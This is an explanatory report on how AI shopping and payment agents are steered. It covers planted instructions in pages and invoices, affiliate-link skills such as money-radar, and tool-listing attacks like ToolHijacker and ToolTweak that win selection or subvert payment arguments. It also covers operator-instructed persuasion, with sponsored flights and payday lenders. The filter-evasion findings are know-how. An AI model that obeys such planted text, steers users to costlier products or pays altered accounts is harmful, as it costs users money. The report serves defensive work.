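# How AI agents that recommend, summarise and pay are steered against their users, and how to prevent it

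## What agents decide for their users and who gains by steering them

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. A tool is an external function, such as a web search or a bank payment, that the model can request and ordinary software runs. Earlier chatbots answered questions and left any action to the user. Agents compare products, summarise documents, open accounts and make payments, but the user often sees only the final answer.

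An agent's choices are worth influencing because someone who finds a way to do it can affect many users at once, without persuading each one. The measured shares of use are still small. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbot recommendations, reports that product and service recommendations made up roughly 2 percent of ChatGPT conversations in the largest published measurement of its use, from 2025. The British department store John Lewis puts the share of searches coming from AI agents at 2.5 percent, up from 0.3 percent a year earlier, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from RUSI, a London security think tank.

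### One request, step by step

Suppose a user wants to send £300 a month to her mother in Manila and types, "Find me a cheap way to send money abroad and set it up."

The software around the model assembles one long text from the standing instructions of the operator (the company that runs the agent service), the user's request, and descriptions of the available tools. The model continues that text with either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a call, the software runs the tool, appends the result and returns the full text to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, and each turn adds text, much of it written by people the user has never met.

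The agent first has to choose a tool that can compare transfer services. It may have suitable tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to agents and calling them. Before MCP appeared in November 2024, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). With MCP, each tool comes with a name, a description and a list of parameters, which the model uses to choose between tools.

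The agent may also load a skill, an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that it reads and follows. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and community marketplaces now hold hundreds of thousands of packages. An MCP tool gives the agent an operation to call, whereas a skill can change how the agent does the whole job. Anyone who can write plain prose can publish one. Li and colleagues report that the major marketplaces require no security review before publication, and that a skill stays trusted after the user approves it once.

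Next, the agent chooses which search results to open from among comparison sites, the services' own pages and a few forum threads. Sellers compete for its attention with generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. The sources an assistant can draw on also depend partly on its operator's licensing deals with publishers.

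The agent picks a service and writes a summary based on what it has read. These are separate decisions, and the summary deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Money transfer services can earn from both a fee and a margin on the exchange rate. If the agent writes "no fee" and leaves out the margin, every sentence in the summary can be accurate and still lead the user to the most expensive service on the list.

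Finally, the agent sets up the transfer by opening an account, entering the mother's bank details and scheduling the first payment. Those details may have come from the user's message, an old email or a saved contact, and anyone who can alter that text can have the money sent to their own account.

### Why instructions and data run together

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from content. In a database attack known as SQL injection, someone types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers learned to prevent this with queries that mark the field as data, so the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such marking. It only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from everything before it, writes David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

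*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares this weakness in language models to one the telephone network once had. Control signals travelled on the same line as speech, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel, but language models have had no equivalent redesign.

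Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that identify it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give each kind its proper authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags work. They trained simple classifiers on identical text in different tags, to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a passage. When they tagged text in the style of a user as tool output, the classifiers gave the tool role a probability of only about 9 to 20 percent; the models mostly represented the text as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. The experiment did not involve shopping, but an agent reading a seller's page relies on the same tags.

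Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. Someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. In the money-transfer case, a similar line in a comparison page might tell the agent to rank one service first. He doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection, and advises them to assume that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

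An agent should treat a web page as data and never take commands from it, but it is meant to follow the instructions in a skill. Even a system that perfectly separated commands from content would therefore let a dishonest skill through.

### How a recommendation earns a commission

Many of the people who would like to influence the agent's choice of transfer service want a referral fee. A merchant gives each referrer an affiliate link, which contains an identifying code. When someone follows the link, the merchant's site records the code, often in a browser cookie. If that visitor then buys something or opens an account within a set period, the merchant pays the referrer a commission. The referrer earns the commission even if a rival would have been cheaper, and when merchants pay different rates, the referrer has an incentive to rank them by commission.

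Readers cannot easily tell who earns money from recommending a product. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) points out that some people who post about products get a commission and others have no connection to the seller. Its Endorsement Guides therefore ask endorsers to disclose any connection that would affect how people weigh an endorsement. The FTC does not treat the guides as regulations, but it may investigate and sue those who ignore them. When an agent condenses a review into one recommendation, it can drop a disclosure that a human reader would have seen at the top of the review.

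Affiliate injection is the abuse of making an agent send users through an attacker's affiliate links without the users' informed consent. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports that the money-radar skill did this. Earning commissions through an agent is not in itself abuse. In February 2026 the automated reviewer at ClawHub (2026), the skill marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, gave a benign rating to FiberAgent, a skill that openly returns affiliate links with cashback.

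### Deceiving through the agent and deceiving the agent

In one form of abuse, someone deceives the user through the agent, whose apparent impartiality makes the deception easier to believe. Copycat shops that appear in a chatbot's answers work this way, and so would a skill that persuades our user to choose a transfer service with a poor exchange rate. She still makes the final choice and could in theory catch the problem.

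In the other form, the attacker deceives the agent rather than a person. RUSI gives the hypothetical example of a small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text giving new bank details, and the agent pays without the owner clicking a bad link or approving the transfer. A scenario from Unit 42, also hypothetical, falls between the two forms. A discount site plants an instruction that adds a gift card for the attacker to the shopping basket, and the user approves the purchase because the screen shows only a total.

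A deployer (the person or organisation that configures an agent and gives it access to tools and money) needs different protections depending on whether a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. Disclosure and a readable comparison can help a person who is about to choose. When no person looks at a payment, the only protection is a limit on what the agent can do.

### Steering without a single instruction

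An injected command is recognisable once someone finds it, but a good deal of steering is only a sentence that makes a product look better. A filter that detects instructions will let that sentence through because it contains none.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price premium such sentences can offset. They showed a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They swapped the order of the products throughout so that position could not explain the result. When GPT-4o chose headphones, a claim to be the best seller with over 10,000 customers offset a premium of 12.9 percent, or about $17 on a $130 pair. "Recommended by audio experts" offset 19.8 percent, and a warning that stock was running low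 offset less than 2 percent.

It is debatable whether this counts as manipulation, because popularity is some evidence of quality and a sensible human shopper might pay something for it. The result of the framing test is harder to excuse, because the two products were described with the same fact. One was described as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers, and the other as returned by 1 out of 10. GPT-4o accepted a premium of 22.3 percent for the positive wording, while Llama-3.3-70B accepted none. The weakness differs from model to model, so a deployer cannot assume that one model's results apply to another. The setting was also artificial, with two options per choice and six product pairs in each of two categories, and GPT-4o is no longer a current model, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts for a live shop.

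### Who steers, and what they gain

Thieves want money or credentials that give access to it. They have tried both forms of abuse, including payment scams aimed at agents. Skill publishers may want commissions, and they have unusually strong influence over the agent because it treats their text as guidance.

Ordinary companies want AI assistants to recommend them. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies using 50 distinct prompts to try to make assistants remember them as trusted sources. Most of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft calls this recommendation poisoning and reports that every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. It counted attempts, and their success rate varied by assistant and over time.

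The operator can also steer an agent directly, because it writes the agent's standing instructions. Advertising is increasing its incentive to do so. Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). Publishers, operators and users want different things from such advertising, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that technical standards alone cannot settle the conflict.

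*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on what an operator could do. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, and the researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a search engine ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent of participants picked one. When a chatbot merely listed those books first, 26.8 percent did, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2 percent did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered this only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could also be chance. Only 22.3 percent of people in the unlabelled persuasion group reported any bias. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, the study shows how far choices moved but doesn't show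 that readers ended up with worse books.

Maier and colleagues tested cases where the user clearly loses. Repeating an experiment by Wu and colleagues, they gave models a standing instruction that mentioned airline sponsors, then offered a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one at $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight in 46.9 percent of trials on average. Asking for a neutral comparison table first cut that rate to 1 percent. When the instruction was to promote payday lenders and the user described financial distress, two older OpenAI models promoted one in all 200 trials.

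An operator can also steer a recommendation by choosing what the agent asks the user beforehand. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this in a synthetic test where the final recommender has no information about sponsorship. Our user's agent might ask how fast the money must arrive, because the favoured service is fast, but not how much cost matters to her. Her truthful answer would then lead to a recommendation that costs her too much.

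### A worksheet for deployers

A deployer can set all this out on one page before giving an agent any access. Each decision gets a row. "Who profits" should include honest businesses and the operator. "Worst loss" should follow David C's advice and assume that an attacker holds the agent's tools, so the figure to enter is what the agent's access permits, which may be far more than the £300 the user had in mind. Rows with a "no" in the last column need attention first. Filled in for the money transfer, it looks like this:

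| Decision | Outside text that reaches it | Who profits | Worst loss | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool or skill | Tool descriptions; marketplace listings; the skill's own instructions | Skill publisher; thief | Every file, login and account the agent can reach | Partly: removing a skill does not recover stolen data |
| Which source | Search results; comparison sites; sellers' pages | Sites that earn referral fees; companies seeking visibility | A shortlist that omits the cheapest service or includes a fake one | Yes, until the user signs up |
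| Which product | Sellers' claims; reviews; the operator's sponsorship instructions | The chosen service; the referrer; the operator | An inflated cost on every monthly transfer, or money paid to a fake service | Partly: she can switch, but may not recover past costs |
| What the summary says | The same pages; anything planted in the agent's memory | Whoever gains from the omission | Approval of an exchange rate the user never saw | Yes, until she acts on it |
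| Whom to pay | Bank details in emails, invoices, web pages or saved contacts | Thief | The whole balance, if no limit applies | Often no, once the money has left |

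## Choosing tools: how a listing wins the agent's choice

An agent picks a tool before seeing it run, relying only on the tool metadata, which is the name, description and parameter list that the publisher wrote. When several tools can do the same job, that text largely determines which publisher receives the call and the data the agent sends with it. For the user who wants to send money to Manila, that data could include her mother's bank details.

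A publisher can take advantage of this just by writing a listing that agents choose more often than its rivals' listings, without breaking into any system. It is often hard to distinguish doing this dishonestly from marketing a good tool.

### The two steps of selection

An agent connected to a marketplace of thousands of tools cannot read every description on each request, so the software first narrows the choice. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in two steps. First, a small model called a retriever turns the user's request and every tool description into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and keeps the k tools whose numbers are closest to those of the request. Second, the language model reads those k descriptions and chooses one tool. In most of the paper's tests, k was five.

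The retriever scores a tool's document only on how closely it resembles the user's request, so a document worded the way people phrase their requests will score well whether or not the tool works.

For the choice itself, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, give a formula:

t* = arg max S(q, O, P, Meta(t)), taken over every tool t in the set T

The agent picks the tool t* with the highest score S, which depends on the user's query (q), what the agent has observed so far (O), the operator's standing instructions (P) and the tool's metadata, Meta(t). The score approximates the model's tendency to choose each tool and can't be read directly from the model. Of the four inputs, only the metadata differs from one tool to the next, and the tool's publisher writes it. A tool's price and reliability record affect the choice only if they appear in the metadata or in something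 else the agent has already read.

A tool's share of requests is the rate at which the retriever shortlists it multiplied by the rate at which the model then chooses it. Suppose five tools compare money transfer services and return identical quotes. If the agent had no reason to favour any of them, each would get 20 percent of requests. One publisher then rewrites its listing so that the retriever shortlists it for 90 percent of requests and the model chooses it in 80 percent of those, which gives it 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, of all requests. The other four share the remaining 28 percent, or 7 percent each if they split it evenly.

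The multiplication also shows that keeping the tool out of the library is more effective than reducing the model's preference for it. A tool that never enters the library gets no requests, however well its description is written. If a defence instead halves the model's preference from 80 to 40 percent, the tool still gets 36 percent of requests, almost twice its fair share.

### ToolHijacker: one document that wins both steps

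In the attack that Shi and colleagues call ToolHijacker, the attacker plants a single tool document designed to be retrieved and then chosen by the agent. The attacker can publish a tool on an open platform but cannot see the other tools, the retriever, the model or the number of tools retrieved (k), and cannot send the agent test queries. They therefore build a stand-in for the system from their own sample requests, tools and models, and tune the document until the stand-in chooses it.

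Shi and colleagues tried this on eight models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They used seven tasks in each of two tool libraries and phrased every task 100 ways. Without the attack, GPT-4o chose a correct tool at least 98 percent of the time. With one planted document, it chose the attacker's tool in 96.4 percent of cases from a library of 199 tools and in 85.1 percent from a library of 9,650. These figures are for the version of the attack that worked better on GPT-4o. Claude 3 Haiku was the least susceptible, but the attack still succeeded at least 70 percent of the time. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier and have successors, so the percentages are evidence of a weakness in the selection process but a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed against a current product.

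One part of the tool's description targets the retriever and the other targets the model. Shi and colleagues tested each part alone on a single task with GPT-4o. With only the retrieval part, the tool made the shortlist every time, but the model chose it in just 5 percent of cases. With only the selection part, the tool made the shortlist in 65 percent of cases and the model chose it in 63 percent of all cases, so the model almost always chose it when it was shortlisted. With both parts, the model chose it 99 percent of the time.

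This also explains why cruder attacks did badly. Hand-written commands telling the model to pick a certain tool succeeded between 0.4 and 32 percent of the time against GPT-4o in the smaller library. A description that contains only a command has little in common with a question about the weather, for example, so the retriever seldom shortlists that tool. An agent with few tools lacks this protection because it reads every description.

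### Attractive metadata with no command in it

Mo and colleagues describe an attack that uses no command. The attacker publishes a tool whose name, description and parameters look valid and appealing, and has no access to the agent's model or standing instructions. A language model proposes listings, a simulated agent chooses between them and ordinary tools, and the best-performing listings become the starting point for the next batch.

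The tests covered ten simulated jobs, such as portfolio management and IT operations. Each agent also had an invented user's personal details and instructions not to disclose them. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The success rates of 81 to 95 percent in Mo and colleagues' abstract apply when the attacker knows the agent's field and its existing tools. Without that knowledge, the attacker succeeded 83 percent of the time against Gemma but only 39 percent against Qwen and 23 percent against GPT-4o-mini. These rates measure how often agents called the planted tool while working through the several subtasks in each job, so they aren't market shares like the 72 percent in the example.

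Asking a language model to write an attractive listing, with no rounds of refinement, succeeded 72 to 90 percent of the time when the attacker knew the field. Appending a direct order to use the tool succeeded 76 to 92 percent of the time. The refined listing usually did better, although the direct order beat it by about eight points on GPT-4o-mini. The refined listing's main advantage is that it contains no order for anyone to find.

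On the three open models, agents completed at least 97 percent of their assigned jobs, while the planted tool collected personal details in nearly every run where they called it. The user would have had little reason to suspect anything, and a deployer who monitors only task completion would miss the data collection.

### ToolTweak and the honest competitor

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker as an ordinary business that runs a working tool in a marketplace. It wants more calls than its rivals get, because more calls bring in more revenue where customers pay per use. It can see every competing listing, a sample of user requests and its own usage figures. It can change its tool's name and description but not the parameters. The attacker uses a language model to rewrite the listing for up to ten rounds, checking after each round how often the agent picks the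 tool, in much the same way that many web companies test two versions of a page.

The researchers took ten tasks from BiasBusters, a study by Blankenstein and colleagues of models' biases when choosing between equivalent tools. Every task had five suitable tools, so each tool's fair share was 20 percent. For comparison, the researchers also tried adding one fixed passage to the target's description. The passage mixed praise and claims of popularity with a direct request to use the tool. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model chose the target. The last two columns show the results after a model reworded the descriptions in neutral language.

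| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed passage | ToolTweak, reworded | Fixed passage, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 37.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 | 32.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 | 30.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 27.2 | 20.4 |

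The 81 percent in the paper's abstract is the result for DeepSeek alone. Llama's 34 percent is much less alarming, though still well above a fair share. The ToolTweak figures are also slightly inflated because they come from the best round for each tool. Most of these models are at least a generation old.

The fixed passage did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models. A publisher can therefore influence the agent's choice without an optimiser or usage data, and deployers should expect boastful listings even from publishers who don't know about this research. The attack reached a share of around 80 percent with knowledge of the marketplace, and still reached around 60 percent without it.

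### What the parameter list gives away

These attacks work mainly through names and descriptions. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examines the parameter schema, which lists the fields a tool accepts, such as a recipient and a subject line. The schema looks purely technical and exists to tell the agent how to call the tool, but the model reads it before deciding whether to do so.

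Schemas vary widely between tools that do the same thing. In metadata for 367,174 MCP tools, the researchers found 169 records named "send_email" with 78 different sets of parameters. They built controlled comparisons from such variants. In each comparison, every tool could do the job and only one feature differed: the server name, tool name, description or schema. They ran five tasks on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026.

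A tool's position in the list also affects whether a model chooses it, which the formula from Mo and colleagues leaves out. Li, Qiao and Gao separated the effect of position from that of metadata with a standard model of choice, in which the chance of picking the tool in position i is proportional to exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ). The term xᵢ is 1 if the tool has one variant of the metadata (usually the more common form) and 0 if it has the other. β measures the effect of that variant, and γᵢ measures the effect of position i.

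Schemas had the largest and most consistent effect. Among effects clearly different from zero, the median size of β was 3.82 for schemas and 1.48 for server names. Since exp(3.82) is about 46, the median schema effect made one tool about 46 times as likely to be chosen as an otherwise identical tool in an equally good position. For server names, the ratio was between 4 and 5.

The models tended to prefer tools with separate, plainly named fields over tools that combined everything in one field. When they chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut that tool's share of the choices to between 1 and 10 percent, while renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35 to 51 percent. "recipient_id" probably did worse because it suggests an internal code, whereas the user has supplied an email address. Adding the same field description to both tools removed the disadvantage.

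That inference is fairly sensible, and the models showed other signs of good judgement in the study. When a request asked for someone to be copied in and only one tool could do it, all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second. But a good tool can still lose nearly all its traffic because a programmer gave a field an uncommon name, and a bad tool can gain traffic by copying the common form.

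Ordinary variation in tool names mattered little. Only 6 of the 29 effects the researchers could estimate were clearly different from zero. But Sneh and colleagues found that models chose two otherwise identical tools at very different rates when their names differed only in a final "1" or "2". They suspect that models read the digit as a ranking. If so, names matter when models read them as claims about the tools.

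When the metadata gave no strong reason to choose one tool over another, the models usually picked the one listed first. In a test with two order-placing tools that differed only in server name or tool name, all five models picked the first one in 92 to 100 percent of trials. The study used single English requests written by a language model, never ran the tools, and kept the models' extended reasoning off or at its minimum. An agent that reasons for longer might choose differently.

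### Skills that match a borrowed prompt

Agents choose between installed skills in a similar way, by comparing the request with each skill's description. BiasBusters had found that a close match in meaning between the two can strongly affect which tool a model prefers. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned that finding into an attack that manipulates both the request and the description. The attacker publishes a skill and, separately, a ready-made prompt of the kind people copy from prompt-sharing sites. Each looks harmless alone, but the prompt asks for things that the skill's description emphasises, so the agent sees an unusually good fit.

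Wang and colleagues tested eight models, each choosing among seven installed skills. The target skill's share of selections rose from 15.2 percent, close to the one in seven expected from an even split, to 63.5 percent. GPT-5.1, the newest of the commercial models, was no safer than the older ones. On workflow tasks, the rate at which it chose the target rose from 1.6 to 83.6 percent. Llama 2 7B showed the smallest average increase of the eight models. A model that is better at matching tasks to skills by meaning may also be easier to steer through a skill's description.

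These conditions are hard to meet, though, because the user must have already installed the attacker's skill and must also reuse the attacker's prompt. When users wrote their own prompts and only the description carried the extra wording, the share rose from 15.4 to 27.4 percent. That figure is more relevant for most deployers. The experiment measured only selection, not any later harm, which depends on what the skill does once the agent loads it.

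### The right tool with the wrong details

A thief sometimes needs to control what the agent enters in a tool as well as which tool it calls. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that does both. An argument is the value the agent enters in one of a tool's fields, such as the path of a file to open or the account to pay. A poisoned description leads the agent to call the attacker's chosen tool and enter the attacker's value instead of the one the user wanted. The tool's code need not be malicious, because it only opens the file or pays the account that the agent specified.

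The attack counted as successful only if the agent both selected the tool and entered the false value. It succeeded in 93.8, 81.5 and 63.8 percent of cases on three sets of tests, averaged over six models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna. These rates were measured after five filters had removed what they could detect. Dai and colleagues attribute the lowest rate to the requests in that set, which stated the exact value to use. In the other two sets, the agent had to work out the value.

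Naming the payee's account in full in the user's request helps, but it is far from a guarantee. The software around the model can protect the user better by comparing each sensitive argument with what the user typed, or with a saved list, before it runs a call, and stopping if they don't match. Ordinary code can do this without reading the tool's description.

A poisoned tool description can do damage even if the agent never selects that tool, because the model reads all the descriptions together. Sneh and colleagues cite earlier work by Beurer-Kellner and Fischer in which one tool's description changed how an agent used other tools. Blocking calls to a suspect tool is therefore too late once the model has read its description.

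### Why filters miss a persuasive listing

An attractive tool listing gets past a filter for instructions because, like a seller's flattering sentence, it contains none. It is a description where a description belongs, and the model is supposed to take it into account. The listing is harmful because it gains an unearned advantage over rival listings, and a filter that checks one text at a time has no rivals to compare it with.

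In tests on ToolHijacker, known-answer detection missed every planted document. This method puts an instruction to repeat a certain phrase before the suspect text. If the model doesn't repeat the phrase, something in the text has probably hijacked it. The planted documents contained no competing instruction, so the model still repeated the phrase. Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, missed most of the planted documents, but each library had only seven, so the exact rates mean little. Two models trained to ignore injected instructions still chose the attacker's tool in 87 to nearly 100 percent of cases.

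Perplexity filtering works no better against ToolTweak. ToolTweak's listings had lower perplexity on average than human-written ones, so a stricter threshold would mostly reject clumsily written listings from honest publishers. ToolTweak's listings were also much longer, and Sneh and colleagues think a classifier using both length and perplexity might separate the two groups, but they did not build one.

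Human reviewers do not reliably catch it either. Wang and colleagues showed pairs of prompts and skill descriptions to seven technically experienced reviewers, who blocked 91.4 percent of the pairs with an open instruction to favour a skill but only 2.9 percent of the subtle ones. Two commercial-style filters, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, blocked 25.4 and 23.1 percent of the subtle attacks, but also 26.5 and 37.5 percent of unmanipulated inputs, so on this attack they were no better than blocking at random.

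Filters are still useful if a deployer applies them to the right text, such as tool descriptions. Dai and colleagues tested five filters, which together caught between 96 and 100 percent of attacks that used stock injection phrases. Each flagged at most 1.3 percent of benign tool descriptions. One of the five was Prompt Guard, which raised many false alarms for Wang and colleagues, probably because their inputs included long, elaborate prompts full of legitimate instructions. Filtering tool descriptions takes few resources and removes crude attacks, but a clean result is almost no evidence that a description is free of a carefully written attack.

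Warnings in the standing instructions also help only partly. Mo and colleagues told agents to reject tools with suspicious metadata and concluded that such defences fail, though their results show some benefit. The warning lowered the attack success rate by less than seven points on every model when the attacker knew the agent's field, and by between 6 and 22 points when the attacker didn't. The largest drop took Gemma from 83 to 61 percent. A deployer might as well include the warning, but it doesn't make the agent safe.

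### Taking the decision away from the publisher's text

The stronger defences reduce how much the publisher's wording can affect which tool the agent chooses, but the evidence for them is limited. Of the measures below, these six studies tested only automatic rewording and, incidentally, random order. The case for the others is based on how agents select tools.

The natural first defence is to make tool descriptions uniform. When Sneh and colleagues had a model reword each description in an objective style, the fixed passage lost most of its effect, as the table shows. ToolTweak lost less of its effect, and GPT-OSS still chose the target tool for 63 percent of requests. An attacker who refined the listing against the defence recovered part of the lost effect on four of the models and all of it on Llama and Qwen. The rewording didn't change the tool names, and because it starts from the publisher's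 text, a false claim can survive in calmer language.

A deployer who writes the descriptions from scratch avoids both problems. The deployer should write the name and parameters too, since Li, Qiao and Gao found the schema so influential. This takes a thin layer of code that shows the model the same fields for every transfer service and translates the call for each one. Replacing the original text also keeps out poisoned descriptions, but it takes work for every tool. Wang and colleagues propose building standard descriptions from a skill's documentation, but warn that heavy rewriting can erase real differences between skills. If only one service pays out in cash, the deployer has to include that in its description.

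Randomising the order of tools removes only the advantage of position. Sneh and colleagues shuffled the tools in all their tests, and DeepSeek still chose the target tool for 81.6 percent of requests. Shuffling does stop one publisher from winning every tie because its name comes first in the alphabet, but it doesn't help the individual user, who gets whichever tool happened to come first. This is harmless when the tools are equivalent, but otherwise the agent needs a better reason to choose.

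Deployers can rank tools by tested performance instead of by their listings. The deployer gives each candidate tool the same tasks with known answers, and ordinary code ranks the tools by the results. For money transfers, the code could ask every tool how many pesos would arrive from £300 and check the replies against the services' real quotes. A tool that hides an exchange-rate margin would fall in the ranking, regardless of its listing. This only works where someone can check the answer. A dishonest tool may also behave well during the test and change later, so the deployer should repeat the test on live requests from time to time.

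Pinning a tool's version guards against changes the publisher makes after approval. Shi and colleagues point out that an MCP server can alter a tool's description once the agent has accepted it. The deployer stores a fingerprint of the tool's name, description and schema, and the software refuses to load the tool if any of them changes. This also keeps a publisher's repeated rewrites, as in ToolTweak, from reaching the agent without review. Pinning doesn't correct a listing that was slanted from the start, and it can't prevent changes in the behaviour of a service that runs on the publisher's own computers if the description stays the same.

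An approved list of tools is the most effective defence because it controls which tools the agent can choose from. ToolHijacker and the attractive metadata attack both depend on adding a new tool to that set. If the software loads only tools that the deployer has named, a stranger's listing can't be selected and its text never reaches the model. The list makes the agent less flexible, however, and a publisher already on it can still try to outdo the others.

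An agent that sends money needs perhaps three or four transfer tools, so a deployer can approve, describe and pin each one by hand and base the choice between them on tested performance. This isn't possible for an assistant that must find unfamiliar tools in an open marketplace. The deployer can filter the tools' descriptions, reword what remains and shuffle the order, but should assume that a determined publisher will still sometimes get its tool chosen. Tools found this way should therefore have no access to money or private files until a person has approved them. That person must judge them by who publishes them and what they do when they run, because reviewers who saw only the text seldom blocked the subtle attacks.

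## Vetting skills that earn money for their publishers

An agent follows the skills installed on it, so a publisher who earns referral fees can build them into the agent's advice without breaking into anything. Unit 42's *OpenClaw's Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* describes a study of ClawHub between February and May 2026 that found five malicious skills the marketplace had not blocked. Three delivered malware. The other two, money-radar and letssendit, made money by exploiting what agents recommended or bought. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

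### money-radar: advice built on referral links

money-radar posed as an adviser on overseas financial products. It compared brokerages, banks, crypto exchanges and remittance services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, so it answered the kind of question our user asked about sending money to Manila.

Each time an agent used the skill, it first downloaded a file from a domain outside ClawHub. Unit 42 had already seen that domain in paste-jacking campaigns, in which a web page swaps the text a visitor copies for a harmful command. The file listed about 60 products in eight categories, with a tracked referral link for each product. A line in Chinese in the skill's instructions said that the links carried referrer tracking and that the agent must always use them.

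Because the list was on a remote server, the publisher could change it after people had installed the skill, without changing the installed files. They could promote different products, switch affiliate partners or send users to whichever offer paid the most. Unit 42 gives no example of the publisher making such a change. It contrasts the skill with older affiliate fraud, which intercepts a link the victim was already about to click. With money-radar, the agent produced both the recommendation and the link, and the user received them as expert advice.

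Unit 42's report doesn't give the number of victims or the earnings for either skill. It also doesn't compare money-radar's products with the alternatives, so readers can't tell whether users ended up with worse accounts.

ClawHub published an automated review of the skill that mentioned the tracked links and advised users to understand the incentive. The review described it as a "clear referral-deal lookup skill" and rated it safe to install because it asked for no credentials and changed no accounts. Anyone who read that page before installing the skill would have known about the commissions. A person who later asked the agent to suggest a bank might not have, and the instruction that Unit 42 quotes discloses the tracking only to the agent.

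### What a steered recommendation is worth

A hypothetical example shows why affiliate injection pays. Suppose 1,000 people install a skill like money-radar and each asks it two financial questions a month. The publisher then gets 2,000 chances a month to recommend a product. If 5 percent lead to a sign-up and each sign-up pays $50, the publisher earns $5,000 a month (2,000 × 0.05 × $50).

All of these inputs are assumptions. With ten installs, which is closer to what ClawHub displays for some affiliate skills, the same calculation gives $50. Income would probably also fall over time, because at this rate the average user would open 1.2 new bank accounts a year, and most people don't keep doing that.

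The commission is the easiest input for the publisher to change. Replacing a product that pays $50 with one that pays $80 raises the monthly income to $8,000, provided users keep following the advice. If the product list is hosted remotely, the publisher only has to edit one file. A legitimate merchant pays the commission, so the publisher doesn't have to find a way to get stolen money out, as a thief would. Users have little reason to complain because they received the account they signed up for.

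### letssendit and Bob P2P: agents as buyers

letssendit used agents to buy something. According to Unit 42, its instructions led agents to pool SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, in a wallet belonging to the skill's operator. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new meme token called SENDIT before allocating any to them. The token then launched on pump.fun, a public trading platform, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. The operator could sell into the rise and leave those buyers with the loss.

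This is front-running, which means buying ahead of trades one knows are coming. It works well here because the token's price follows a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy. In a simplified example, the price starts at 1 cent and rises by 1 cent for every 1,000 tokens sold. The operator pays $15 for the first 1,000 tokens. Later buyers pay $585 for the next 9,000, which takes the price to 11 cents. The operator then sells those 1,000 tokens back for $105, making $90. If the later buyers also sell everything after that, they get $495, so they lose the $90 that the operator gained.

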